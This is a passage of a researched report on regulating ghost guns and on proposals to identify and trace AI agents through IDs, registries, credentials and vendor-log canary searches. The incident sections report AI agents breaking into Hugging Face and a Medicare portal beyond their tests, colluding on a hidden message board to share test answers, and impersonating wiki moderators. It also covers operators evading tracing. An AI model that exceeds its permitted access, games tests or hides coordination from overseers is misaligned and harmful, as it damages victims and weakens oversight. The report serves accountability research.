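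On 17 August 2026, Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas held that the rule's definitions violated the Second Amendment. The Supreme Court had overturned his earlier decision against the rule. Under the Second Amendment, the government has to show that a gun law fits the country's historical tradition. The government cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. O'Connor answered that those laws were meant to prevent accidents, while this rule is meant to help police trace guns and to keep guns from people barred from owning them.

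He also found the definitions too vague, because ATF weighs eight factors to decide whether someone can "readily" complete a part. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026) summarises his concern that people must guess whether a part is regulated. The complaint is fair, but a clearer test can be easier to evade. When ATF's test depended on how finished a part was, companies designed products that fell just short of the threshold. A vaguer test is harder to design around because companies can't tell exactly where the line is, but that also makes it harder for honest sellers to follow.

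The injunction protects only the kit company Defense Distributed and current and future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and it covers only four of the company's products. Everyone else must still obey the rule, according to The Signal's *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era ‘ghost gun’ restrictions* (2026). But the number of people protected can grow as the foundation recruits members.

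It is unclear whether the government has appealed. Everytown's lawyers expected a prompt appeal. However, CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* (2026) reports that Trump ordered the Justice Department not to appeal a different ruling that loosened gun restrictions.

An appeal would go to the Fifth Circuit, which has since made the government's task harder. In *United States v. Deare* (19 November 2026), the court held that the Second Amendment covers gun sales and sent a challenge to the federal licensing requirement back to a lower court. The government can still win such cases by showing historical support for the law. If it lost *Deare*, serial-number requirements could be weakened for much more than kits, because only licensees have to number guns.

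### Printed guns and the states

The 2022 rule did little about guns that people make with 3D printers, because there is often no kit and so no seller to regulate. Cheap home printers can now make gun parts from ordinary plastic. After the rule, Defense Distributed shifted its business towards a desktop machine that makes gun frames from metal. The Trace reports that the company is still much smaller than Polymer80 was.

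Printed guns remain rare in crime. Stefan Schaufelbühl and other researchers in Switzerland and Canada analysed more than 180 reports worldwide of printed guns linked to crime and found only eight cases in which someone had fired one. They published this before December 2024, when a gunman allegedly used a partly printed weapon to kill the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York. The number of reports depends on what journalists and police notice. ATF didn't improve how its tracing system records printed guns until August 2024, so its figures up to 2023 can't show how fast the share of printed guns is growing.

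Since 1 January 2026, California has had a new criminal offence of facilitating the unlawful manufacture of a firearm and a new kind of civil claim against anyone who does so, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Releases Informational Bulletin on New Ghost Gun Laws*. The law grew out of warnings in the state's 2024 report about companies that supply printers, milling machines and digital gun designs. By August 2026 the California Assembly had also passed a bill to require gun-blocking software in 3D printers, though Assembly passage alone does not make it law.

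The main argument for the facilitation law is that someone who publishes a design or sells a machine for making guns is easier to find than each person who uses it, as Polymer80 was easier to find than its customers. But a digital design needs no factory, and copies stay available after the publisher stops. Lawmakers also face a legal obstacle, since federal law still lets most adults make guns for personal use and O'Connor's ruling treats that as part of a constitutional right. In Defense Distributed's years-long fight over its designs, a 2018 settlement with the Justice Department let it publish them online, but a federal judge declared the settlement illegal the next year.

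Software that blocks gun printing already exists. In November 2024 the Spanish company Print&Go launched a program that compares each print job with a database of known gun designs and uses AI to recognise the shapes of common parts. Its founder says schools need it because a few teachers cannot watch every machine. That is a good reason to offer the software, but a law requiring it would also have to deal with printer owners who don't want it to work.

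Colour copiers that refuse to copy banknotes are an encouraging precedent for printers that refuse to make gun parts, but banknotes are easier to recognise because central banks could put a distinctive feature on every one. Nobody controls the shape of a gun part, and software may confuse one with a harmless bracket. A requirement for new printers would also miss those that people already own. Blocking adds no tracing mark, so any gun that the software fails to stop is no easier to trace than before.

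Researchers have also studied whether the marks a printer leaves on plastic could help trace printed guns. No register links those marks to the printers' owners, so they would mostly help police match a gun to a printer they had already seized.

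## Proposals for identifying AI agents, 2024 to 2026

American gunmakers had numbered their products for decades before home-made guns became common, but people can already run AI agents without any mark while researchers and companies are still designing marks for them. The designs differ mainly in who issues the mark and whether anyone has to check it.

### An ID for each instance

In the 2024 design by Chan and colleagues, each instance of an AI system (roughly one chat session) has its own ID. When a user opens a new chat, the deployer, which is the company that runs the system for users, generates the ID as a unique string with one part for the system and another for the instance. The deployer links the ID to the system's documentation, a database of incidents involving that system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it. The agent then sends its ID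 with each request to an outside service, which can check the ID or just store it.

In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps on other companies' systems, and each gives the telephone service an ID linked to the original agent's. The service stores the IDs with its call records. When victims complain, police follow the links back to the first agent and its user, with a warrant for the deployers' logs if they need one. Chan and colleagues concede that police could perhaps do the same by tracing internet addresses, so the ID might only save them time.

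A relying party needs to know that nobody changed the ID in transit, that the named issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Ordinary web encryption protects against tampering, and the issuer's digital signature shows who issued the ID. To show that the ID belongs to the agent, the deployer could bind it cryptographically to each of the agent's outputs, as some systems already bind a record of a photograph's origin to the image. The relying party must still trust the issuer, a problem the paper leaves aside.

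The design has gaps that its authors acknowledge. A deployer can't give an ID to an agent it doesn't know about, such as one that a user builds at home by combining two hosted systems. For self-hosted agents, the authors suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites, but leave the details to later work. People could also lend their IDs or use them to buy things for others.

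Chan and colleagues therefore recommend only limited experiments, mainly with large payments and services that contact people. They would still let agents without an ID use services, perhaps with a cap on requests, which is a much weaker rule than the one for cars without number plates.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) later split agent identification into three parts in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Identity binding confirms who a person or company is, for example through an existing login, and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. In certification, an auditor or another party vouches for a fact about the agent, such as which tools it can use. The agent ID holds the certificates and any bound identity. An ID without a bound identity can therefore show that the same agent visited two websites, but not whose agent it is.

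A certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. The 2025 paper cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checks. Research from 2009 found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without it. Some facts about an agent may also be impossible to certify, such as whether it will ever break a safety rule.

Chan and colleagues expect digital platforms to drive adoption of identity binding. Customers may prefer to hire an agent if a known person answers for it, and platforms want to stop fraud by people with many fake accounts. But an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, so the first companies to adopt one would gain little.

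### Labels that agents give themselves

The simplest mark is a label that an agent's operator applies without needing anyone's permission. Programs already send a name with each request to a website, but the name doesn't prove their identity. Websites can publish a file, robots.txt, that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. Compliance is voluntary, and some popular agent systems ignore the file, according to the latest Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

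A digital signature makes a label much harder to fake. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests with HTTP Message Signatures, a web standard. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, uses parts of the same standard in a scheme called Web Bot Auth. The operator signs each request from its agents, and the website checks the signature against the operator's published key, much as Windows checks a signed program.

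The signature shows that a request came from OpenAI's agent, but not which customer was using it. The only public register is the list of keys, so finding the customer depends on OpenAI's own records. A website can learn very little from an unsigned request, which could come from a person, an older program or an agent whose operator doesn't want to identify it.

Some operators have a commercial reason not to identify their agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over the shopping agent in its Comet browser. The complaint alleged that the agent entered customers' accounts while posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon wanted shopping agents to identify themselves and wanted to be able to block them. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer has the same permissions as the customer, which implies that it need not identify itself. A federal judge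 granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and Perplexity appealed.

Amazon has good reason to know what is using its site, but it also sells advertising and has its own shopping assistant, so it could use a label to shut out a competitor. Amazon sued under computer-misuse law, and the central question is whether a website can refuse an agent that a customer has authorised. A final win for Amazon would help websites set conditions for agents but would not create a general duty for agents to identify themselves.

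### Registries that know the principal

A registry can connect an agent to its principal without making the principal's name public. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, regulators and standards bodies. The agent registers with an independent registry, which links it to its principal and issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", a code the agent shows to the parties it deals with. Only the registry can match the code to a name, as with a number plate.

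In existing login systems, "pairwise" means each website sees a different code for the same user, so websites can't easily combine their records. Hadfield and colleagues don't say whether agents would have a different code for each relying party. This matters for privacy because a single code would let companies follow an agent from one website to the next.

The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, listing the AI models it uses, the tests they have been through, the company that provides the agent, its principal, what it may do and who authorised it. A relying party could check nothing, confirm only that the agent has a code, or ask for particular parts of the profile. For example, a bank might want proof that the agent may transfer a large sum, while a news website might not check anything. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through a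 legal process after the agent had caused harm.

This plan could start without a new law or government body, because it builds on existing and proposed standards. But if checking is optional, many of the codes may go unused. Hadfield and colleagues also don't explain how the registry would verify a principal's identity. People who wanted to sign malware have often deceived certificate authorities at this step. Hadfield and colleagues say that any system must track agents that split, copy themselves or merge, and must work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but they don't yet have a way to meet these requirements.

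In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry that would record each agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. Machine-readable legal terms would set out what the agent may do, and a program would check its actions against those terms while the agent is working. Revocation would end the agent's legal authority.

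This would put a check before the action as well as a trace after it, but it is far more ambitious than a list of names. Drafters would have to write terms that software could apply to situations they had not foreseen. Blycha and colleagues list drafting and people who stay outside the system among the design's limits, and they still need to test it in practice.

### Credentials that services demand

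A bank, platform or cloud provider can refuse to serve an agent until it shows an acceptable credential. These companies control something the agent needs, so they are a natural place to require identification. Many already know who their customers are, and banks are legally required to check.

OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons, shows how this could work. The customer logs in with an identity provider and approves a task for the agent. The provider issues a token, a signed message that can name both the customer and the agent. The token can also limit what the agent may do and for how long. The agent shows the token to the bank, which checks the signature, the limits and the expiry date before moving any money. According to Bengio and colleagues, the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, recommends that agents act openly on a user's behalf instead of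 appearing to be the user.

Cloud companies have begun to sell similar services. Google Cloud ties each agent's credential to the environment where the agent runs, so a thief can't use it elsewhere. Alibaba Cloud manages agents' identities from the prototype stage and protects the credentials they use to reach other services.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry report in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared keys. If ten agents share a key, a service can tell which organisation they belong to but not which agent made a mistake.

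OAuth also works better for one agent than for a chain of them. Suppose a customer lets an agent spend £500 on a trip. The agent gives a second agent £200 to book a hotel, and that agent gives a third £50 to reserve a parking space. Each step should reduce what the next agent may do, and the car park should be able to check the whole chain back to the customer. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use that makes this check possible. Asking the customer to approve each step would solve the problem for three agents but not for thousands.

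A token is also usually specific to one service. The bank can connect an agent's payments to a customer, but its token doesn't reveal what the same agent did at a travel website, as Chan and colleagues point out. Investigators would have to combine records from several companies.

Strict rules could also push agents to use systems the rules don't cover. Hadfield and colleagues worry that an agent without access to a bank could turn to cryptocurrency, which has no built-in identity checks and makes payments hard to reverse. They think economy-wide identity checks would be onerous and hard to apply evenly. As a first step, they suggest that AI companies train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to use it. This could reduce accidents, but it wouldn't stop people from telling their agents to use cryptocurrency.

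### Identity anchored in hardware

Anyone with a model's weights can run many identical copies, and a private key stored in an ordinary file can be as easy to copy as the agent itself. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce a rule that an identity belongs to only one instance unless the identity is linked to hardware.

A hardware-anchored identity keeps the private key in a secure chip, as software publishers must now do with their signing keys. The machine produces a signed report of the software it is running. An issuer checks the report and gives the agent a short-lived certificate. A relying party later checks the certificate and asks for a fresh signature, which shows that the agent still has access to that chip. This method identifies a machine, just as the dots on a printed page identify a printer, so investigators would still need rental or sales records to find the principal.

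Data centres already use a related standard, SPIFFE. It checks a running program before giving it a short-lived certificate, though it doesn't always need a special chip. Otsuka and colleagues note that this check proves only that a trusted program is connected, not what it will do next. An agent can keep its certificate while a malicious message causes it to do something its principal never wanted.

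AIMS, a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards, would adapt such methods to agents. It combines existing standards and covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement. The draft is an individual submission, so its publication doesn't imply IETF endorsement. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found that the draft left important security questions unresolved and some security sections unwritten.

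*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes binding an agent's identity to its model, its usual behaviour, a cryptographic key and a human owner who has delegated authority to it. The design avoids special hardware so that it can work on more machines. The paper proves several security guarantees, but these depend on its assumptions. If somebody secretly replaces the model, the agent's behaviour should stop matching its record. However, the same model can respond differently to the same request, so the behaviour check must tolerate some variation, and a replacement that behaves much like the original might pass.

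### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues think "thin" identity, which ties an agent's actions to a human principal, will not be enough. They also want "thick" identity, which would separate AI systems into stable actors with coherent goals, so that the law could penalise the actors themselves. They compare an agent to a shop worker who commits a murder. Punishing only the employer would be odd, because the employer often couldn't have foreseen or prevented the crime. Similarly, a person can choose and instruct an agent carefully and still be unable to predict everything it will do.

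The proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. The owners register the A-corp and disclose their names, and the registry stores the A-corp's public keys. An AI manager receives the master private key and issues tokens with narrower powers to other agents. One agent might be allowed to read network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. A seller checks the token against the registry before accepting an order. The A-corp can own property, make contracts and be sued.

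The law would treat every action with a valid token as the A-corp's own. The A-corp could not avoid liability by blaming one of its agents, because the law would not recognise that agent as a separate actor. Investigators would follow the signatures back to the A-corp and its owners, without having to decide whether seventeen copies of an assistant were one agent or seventeen.

Thick identity is supposed to emerge from the A-corp's need for money and computing power. An AI manager with almost any goal needs both and could lose them by giving broad powers to an agent with different goals, so it has a reason to share control only with agents it trusts. A-corps whose managers choose badly would lose lawsuits or waste their assets and eventually fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to act as coherent units that respond to legal penalties, much as companies do.

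The comparison with companies is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that AI managers would behave this way. Selection also works only after some A-corps have failed, and their victims would bear part of the harm. In a footnote, the paper concedes that an owner whose goals differ from the AI's might withdraw all the assets and close the A-corp. If an AI manager expected this, the threat of a court taking the assets would presumably influence it less.

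An A-corp's owners would normally risk only the money they had put in. This limit could encourage people to adopt A-corps, but also to put a risky agent in one with almost no money. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already hold owners personally liable for fraud or for giving a company too little capital, and that lawmakers could remove the limit if it caused problems.

They expect some businesses to insist on dealing with A-corps, so that there is someone to sue if a deal goes wrong. But they think voluntary adoption would not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check the AI's credentials beforehand, and a dishonest agent can claim an affiliation it doesn't have. A seller of illegal goods may want the buyer to be anonymous. Even an honest business may prefer not to check credentials, because checking costs money and could drive customers away.

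Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents that take significant actions in public to belong to a registered A-corp, and to require businesses to check the agents' credentials. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused. A narrower version would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

Hadfield and colleagues doubt that agents need legal personhood. Negligence, property and company law can already hold people responsible for their agents, and a new legal entity could help them shift the blame. Some lawmakers are interested anyway. Delaware introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July 2026, and Argentina's Congress was considering a proposal from President Javier Milei in August.

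### What governments require

Governments have published a lot of guidance on agent identity but few rules. The table draws on the surveys by Bengio and colleagues and Otsuka and colleagues:

| Measure | What it covers | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | Yes, from August 2026 |
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), concept paper | How to identify agents and control their access | No |
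| NIST, AI Agent Standards Initiative | Technical standards for agents | No |
| Singapore, framework for agentic AI | Tracking each agent and who is accountable for it | No, it is guidance |
| China, 2026 implementation guide | A central platform for registering agents | Not until a rule requires registration |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Traceable identity as one of ten principles for managing agents | No |

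The European duty is the only one in the table that companies must already obey, and it requires a label, not a tracing mark. As Chan and colleagues noted in 2024, a person may learn that a caller is an AI system without learning which system it is. The person may also not learn who sent it. The act's further transparency rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk concern information for the organisations that use those systems.

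China's proposed platform would come closest to a national register. People could look up an agent's developer, how it is deployed, what it can do and whether it has passed compliance checks. Bengio and colleagues do not include the principal in their list of these details, so a search would lead to the developer, which might not know who was using the agent. A Chinese standards committee is also writing national standards for agents' identity codes and credentials.

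The United States had no federal law on AI identity in April 2026, according to Otsuka and colleagues. NIST develops standards but doesn't regulate companies, and its concept paper didn't explain how to implement agent identity. Bills such as Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would take effect only if Congress passed them.

The Singapore Consensus has no legal force either, and its introduction calls it a scientific consensus, not a policy document. It is still useful evidence of agreement because its contributors include researchers from American and Chinese companies. They report more agreement on how to attribute agents' actions than on how to detect and remedy harm. It is much easier to agree that agents should be traceable than to agree on who may look up an agent's principal.

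### Privacy objections and replies

A register of AI agents can be used to trace anyone's agent, not only a criminal's. In a 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. They add that the times and details of an agent's actions could reveal its user even without a name. A government could demand the database that links IDs to accounts, or a hacker could steal it.

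An agent's ID could also help companies build profiles of its user. An agent that works for someone for years may reveal a lot about that person's preferences, and companies could record its ID as they now record cookies. Advertisers could then try to influence what the agent buys, and political groups could try to influence how its user votes. Services might also use IDs to rank users and unfairly refuse to serve some of them.

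The usual way to protect privacy is to separate the mark from the name. Arbel and colleagues compare their credential to a bank card. A shop learns that the card is valid, but the bank withholds the customer's details unless a legal process requires it to disclose them. Hadfield and colleagues would add limits on what the registry collects, clear rules on who may use the data, and a neutral party to hold the most sensitive records. Most of these proposals would also require more information only when the stakes are higher.

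These measures would protect people from shops and advertisers better than from governments. A neutral party in a country with weak courts might have to hand over its records on demand. Even where courts are strong, officials may find new uses for a register, as police did when they used printer dots, first meant for tracing counterfeit banknotes, to trace forged train tickets.

The bank-card comparison also fits the A-corp badly. Arbel and colleagues want owners to disclose their names when they form an A-corp, and they want changes of ownership on the public record. The credential identifies the A-corp, so a shop could look up its owner. Giving people the privacy of a bank card would require closing the ownership records to the public, and victims would then need a court or the registry to find out whom to sue.

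People who don't use agents could be affected too. Arbel and colleagues say their law would put no new identity requirements on people acting for themselves. But a business that must check every agent has to work out first which visitors are agents. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that people may have to prove they are not AI. If a business faced penalties for letting an unregistered agent through, asking every visitor for identification might be its safest choice.

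## Tracing AI agents after incidents, 2025 to 2026

Investigators have so far had to trace AI agents without the registries and credentials researchers have proposed. In the incidents that became public in 2025 and 2026, they relied mainly on the logs of the companies that ran the models, along with server records, login credentials and account names.

### Two investigations of one intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download. Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected and contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but didn't know which model the agents used, or whether it ran on a vendor's servers or the attacker's own.

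The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies worked this out. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research systems, but staff at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face login credentials among files from an account that the agents had been using at another company.

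OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its investigators knew an attacker had taken them. The investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI publicly identified itself on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

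The server name was the closest thing to a tracing mark in this case, and it was there by accident. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had recognised the name before the two companies compared evidence. With more time, Hugging Face might have traced the incident to OpenAI without help. But the actual match depended on OpenAI investigating its own systems and telling the victim what it found, which a criminal would not have done.

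OpenAI could have found its agents sooner. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That fits the alert of 19 July, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI noticed the activity only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat.

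Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to agents communicating through an improvised message board. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. An internal team had seen an agent use the board a month before the alert.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face at least knew that it had an intruder. In Australia, the victim seems to have learned of the breach only when OpenAI wrote to it. An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

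| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---:|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
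| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its email told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. The government then announced the incident publicly in late September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

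The agency would probably not have read a mark on the agent's requests, because nobody there was looking for an intruder. A mark also would not have shortened the gap of at least 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. The case is better evidence that a vendor's logs are useful, since OpenAI could still use them to connect the agent to the portal almost two months later. But OpenAI was searching its own test and training runs, and a similar search through customers' sessions would raise privacy objections.

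The same kind of review turned up many more cases. By 26 September OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed four further incidents in October, and that it rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them. It would be useful to know how many of the organisations had noticed anything before OpenAI wrote to them.

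### Agents that named their maker

Outsiders have also traced OpenAI's agents without the company's help. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which four researchers published on collusion.wiki on 4 September 2026, describes about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on a little-used German wiki. The agents were sharing answers to a test. According to Fortune (2026), roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher.

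Those names are weak evidence on their own, and the same agents impersonated the wiki's moderators. The wiki's visitor records are better evidence. Internet addresses connected with OpenAI first visited the site on 21 June, and the agents' edits stopped almost completely the next day. OpenAI confirmed the episode the day after the researchers published and acknowledged not having disclosed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

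Other researchers then looked for the agents elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that they found close to 30 edits on a chemistry teacher's wiki and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites. They also linked traffic in a university's public web statistics to the agents. The researchers could find these traces only because the agents had used sites with public records. Volunteers would find no such records of a scam conducted through private messages.

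### A customer's agent

In these three cases the AI company was the agent's principal. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted, and disclosed in November 2025, instead involved misuse by a customer. A suspected Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty targets. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites the campaign as evidence that even sophisticated attackers depend on vendor-hosted models. It also cites a lone operator who used Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies.

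In both campaigns the attackers' requests passed through a vendor, which could log them against an account. That is a notable risk for an intelligence service to take, and it suggests that the attackers thought the better model was worth it. An account alone would rarely prove that a government was responsible, which may be why the group is still only "suspected" of state backing. The two examples also can't show what share of attackers use hosted models, because a vendor can discover only the campaigns that run on its own servers.

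### Asking vendors to search their logs

Chocron and colleagues want to make it routine to link a victim's evidence to a vendor's logs. A victim can see what an agent does but not which account is behind it. The vendor has the account and a record of every request to the model, but usually doesn't know what the agent did with the answers. Investigators can already link the two by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. This works for individual cases but is too slow if agents cause many incidents.

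The method uses what security researchers call a canary, distinctive content that someone plants to see where it turns up. Suppose an agent is sending scam messages to pensioners. The police take over one victim's side of the conversation and mention an invented reference code at 14:03. To write a reply, the agent has to pass the message to its model, so the model vendor's log records the code next to an account. The police then send the code to each participating vendor and ask it to search the few minutes around 14:03. The vendor that finds the code can warn the customer, suspend the account or preserve the evidence. It can also disclose the customer's identity if the police have the legal authority to ask for it.

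The operator doesn't have to cooperate at any point, because an agent on a hosted model sends the vendor what it reads as part of its normal work. It does this even if the operator hasn't registered it or given it a credential.

Exact codes can get lost for innocent reasons, such as when speech recognition gets one wrong or an agent summarises a long conversation before passing it on. Chocron and colleagues therefore also test "semantic" canaries, which are properties of the content, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. A single property, such as an angry caller, can match many sessions, so the authority uses a combination. In the messaging test it picks a few properties at random from a list of 30, which allows 142,506 different sets of five. The vendor runs a small classifier over every session active at the time and reports those with at least a set number of the chosen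 properties.

### What the tests found

The researchers tried the method in three settings. For messaging agents, they had a small language model write 200,000 conversations of twelve turns each, covering 41 everyday scenarios. For agents that collect information from the web, they planted canaries in a sample of 10,000 real pages and used about 200,000 other pages for comparison. For hacking agents, they built their own and gave it fifteen practice exercises on isolated servers.

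When the operator did not interfere, the search found every exact code planted in a conversation or in an exercise server's responses. On web pages, success depended mainly on whether the code reached the model. Most ordinary text-extraction software kept the visible codes. Extraction by a language model lost more of them, but the top eight of 30 kinds, the only ones the paper plots, each still got through more than 60 per cent of the time.

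Semantic canaries also found most of the marked sessions, but with more false matches. These are the results with five properties:

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked items found | Unmarked items matched by mistake |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

A vendor can reduce false matches by requiring more properties, but detection also falls. If it requires all five properties on web pages, false matches fall to 2.0 per cent and it finds 86.3 per cent of the marked pages. If it requires six of nine properties in conversations, false matches fall to 0.2 per cent and detection to 79 per cent.

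Even a low false-match rate produces many false matches when a vendor serves many customers at once. If 10,000 conversations are active during the search window and one is the scammer's, about 150 innocent conversations would also match at a rate of 1.5 per cent. The stricter setting would cut that to about 20 but miss the scammer about one time in five. Chocron and colleagues therefore intend the result as a ranked list for staff to review.

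A second canary could shorten the list. At the 1.5 per cent setting, only about two of the 10,000 innocent conversations would match both searches if the errors were independent. The errors probably wouldn't be fully independent, because a long conversation that covers many subjects could match almost any combination.

When operators resisted, detection fell slightly in some tests and severely in others, and resistance often made the agent worse at its task.

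These rates are provisional because the researchers did not search a real vendor's logs. Real customers' conversations are likely to be more varied than ones written by a single small model, which could raise or lower the rate of false matches. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones used for comparison, and Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that the extra length may account for some of the detection.

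### What the method depends on

The protocol assumes a cooperative vendor that keeps its logs for long enough, preserves the link between each session and an account, searches honestly and avoids tipping off the customer. The vendor also has to confirm that each request from the authority, which might be a police force or a platform's abuse team, is genuine and has a legitimate basis. The authority needs a way to get content to the agent and must know roughly when the agent read it. This is fairly easy with an agent that answers messages, but much harder with one that chooses its own targets and may never return.

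A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. The agent may have used a vendor that refused to take part, such as one in a hostile country. The logs may be gone, or the classifier may have missed the session. A successful search leads only to an account, which someone may have stolen or opened under a false name.

Chocron and colleagues count any sufficiently long passage that the agent read as an exact canary, if it is unique within the search window. Hugging Face could therefore have used their method without planting anything in advance, by sending vendors distinctive text that its servers had returned to the intruder. That might have identified OpenAI in less than the four days it took, but only if OpenAI had searched its internal test runs as well as its customers' sessions. The method would not have helped in the Medicare case, because the agency apparently didn't know there was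 anyone to trace.

The search also poses a privacy risk. The vendor runs it, so the authority doesn't see unrelated customers' sessions, but a government could put an unusual phrase on a dissident website and ask vendors which accounts' agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues propose that vendors reject requests without a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests and keep records for audit, but these safeguards depend on the vendor being free to refuse.

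### Agents with no outside log

The protocol cannot find an agent whose operator runs the model on machines they control, because no vendor receives the text. Chocron and colleagues put such agents outside their scope. Self-hosted agents are like guns made without serial numbers. The model's licence and country of origin do not affect whether the protocol can find an agent. A company that serves a downloadable model, such as OpenRouter or Fireworks AI, can search its logs just as OpenAI or Anthropic can.

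People also have good reasons to host a model themselves. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July intrusion with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the intrusion data resembled an attack. It then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

In late 2026 the best downloadable models are Chinese and some months behind the leading hosted ones. That gap, along with the cost and trouble of running a large model, gives a serious attacker a reason to use a hosted model even though the vendor logs its use. But the hosted models' advantage on any particular task is temporary. If an attack needs the best hosted model today, a downloadable one may well be able to do it within a year, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

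Some tasks don't need a leading model. Chocron and colleagues based their own hacking agent on Qwen 3.5-9B, a downloadable Chinese model small enough to run on a good home computer, and it solved 46 per cent of the exercises. They had adjusted the difficulty so that the exercises would be neither trivial nor impossible, so the 46 per cent is a poor guide to how the agent would do against real targets.

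Honest businesses already use Chinese downloadable models widely. It is hard to estimate the size of the unmarked supply from this, because a business that uses such a model through a hosting company still leaves a log there. Counting downloads wouldn't give its size either, since one download can be copied privately any number of times.

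## Agent identification designs tested against non-compliance

An agent that runs on its operator's own computer leaves no vendor log, so investigators can trace it only if it leaves some other mark. Designing a mark is easy when operators cooperate, but three groups may not. Careless operators mean no harm but set an agent up badly or neglect to register it. Criminals will pay to hide their identity, but only up to a limit. States have their own engineers and computers, and can run their own registers.

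Damage to a gun's serial number shows that someone tampered with it, but an AI agent's unsigned web request looks the same whether someone stripped out the signature or the agent never had one. A relying party therefore has to treat both cases alike, and a law that punished only removing marks would be very hard to enforce.

### Labels and instance IDs

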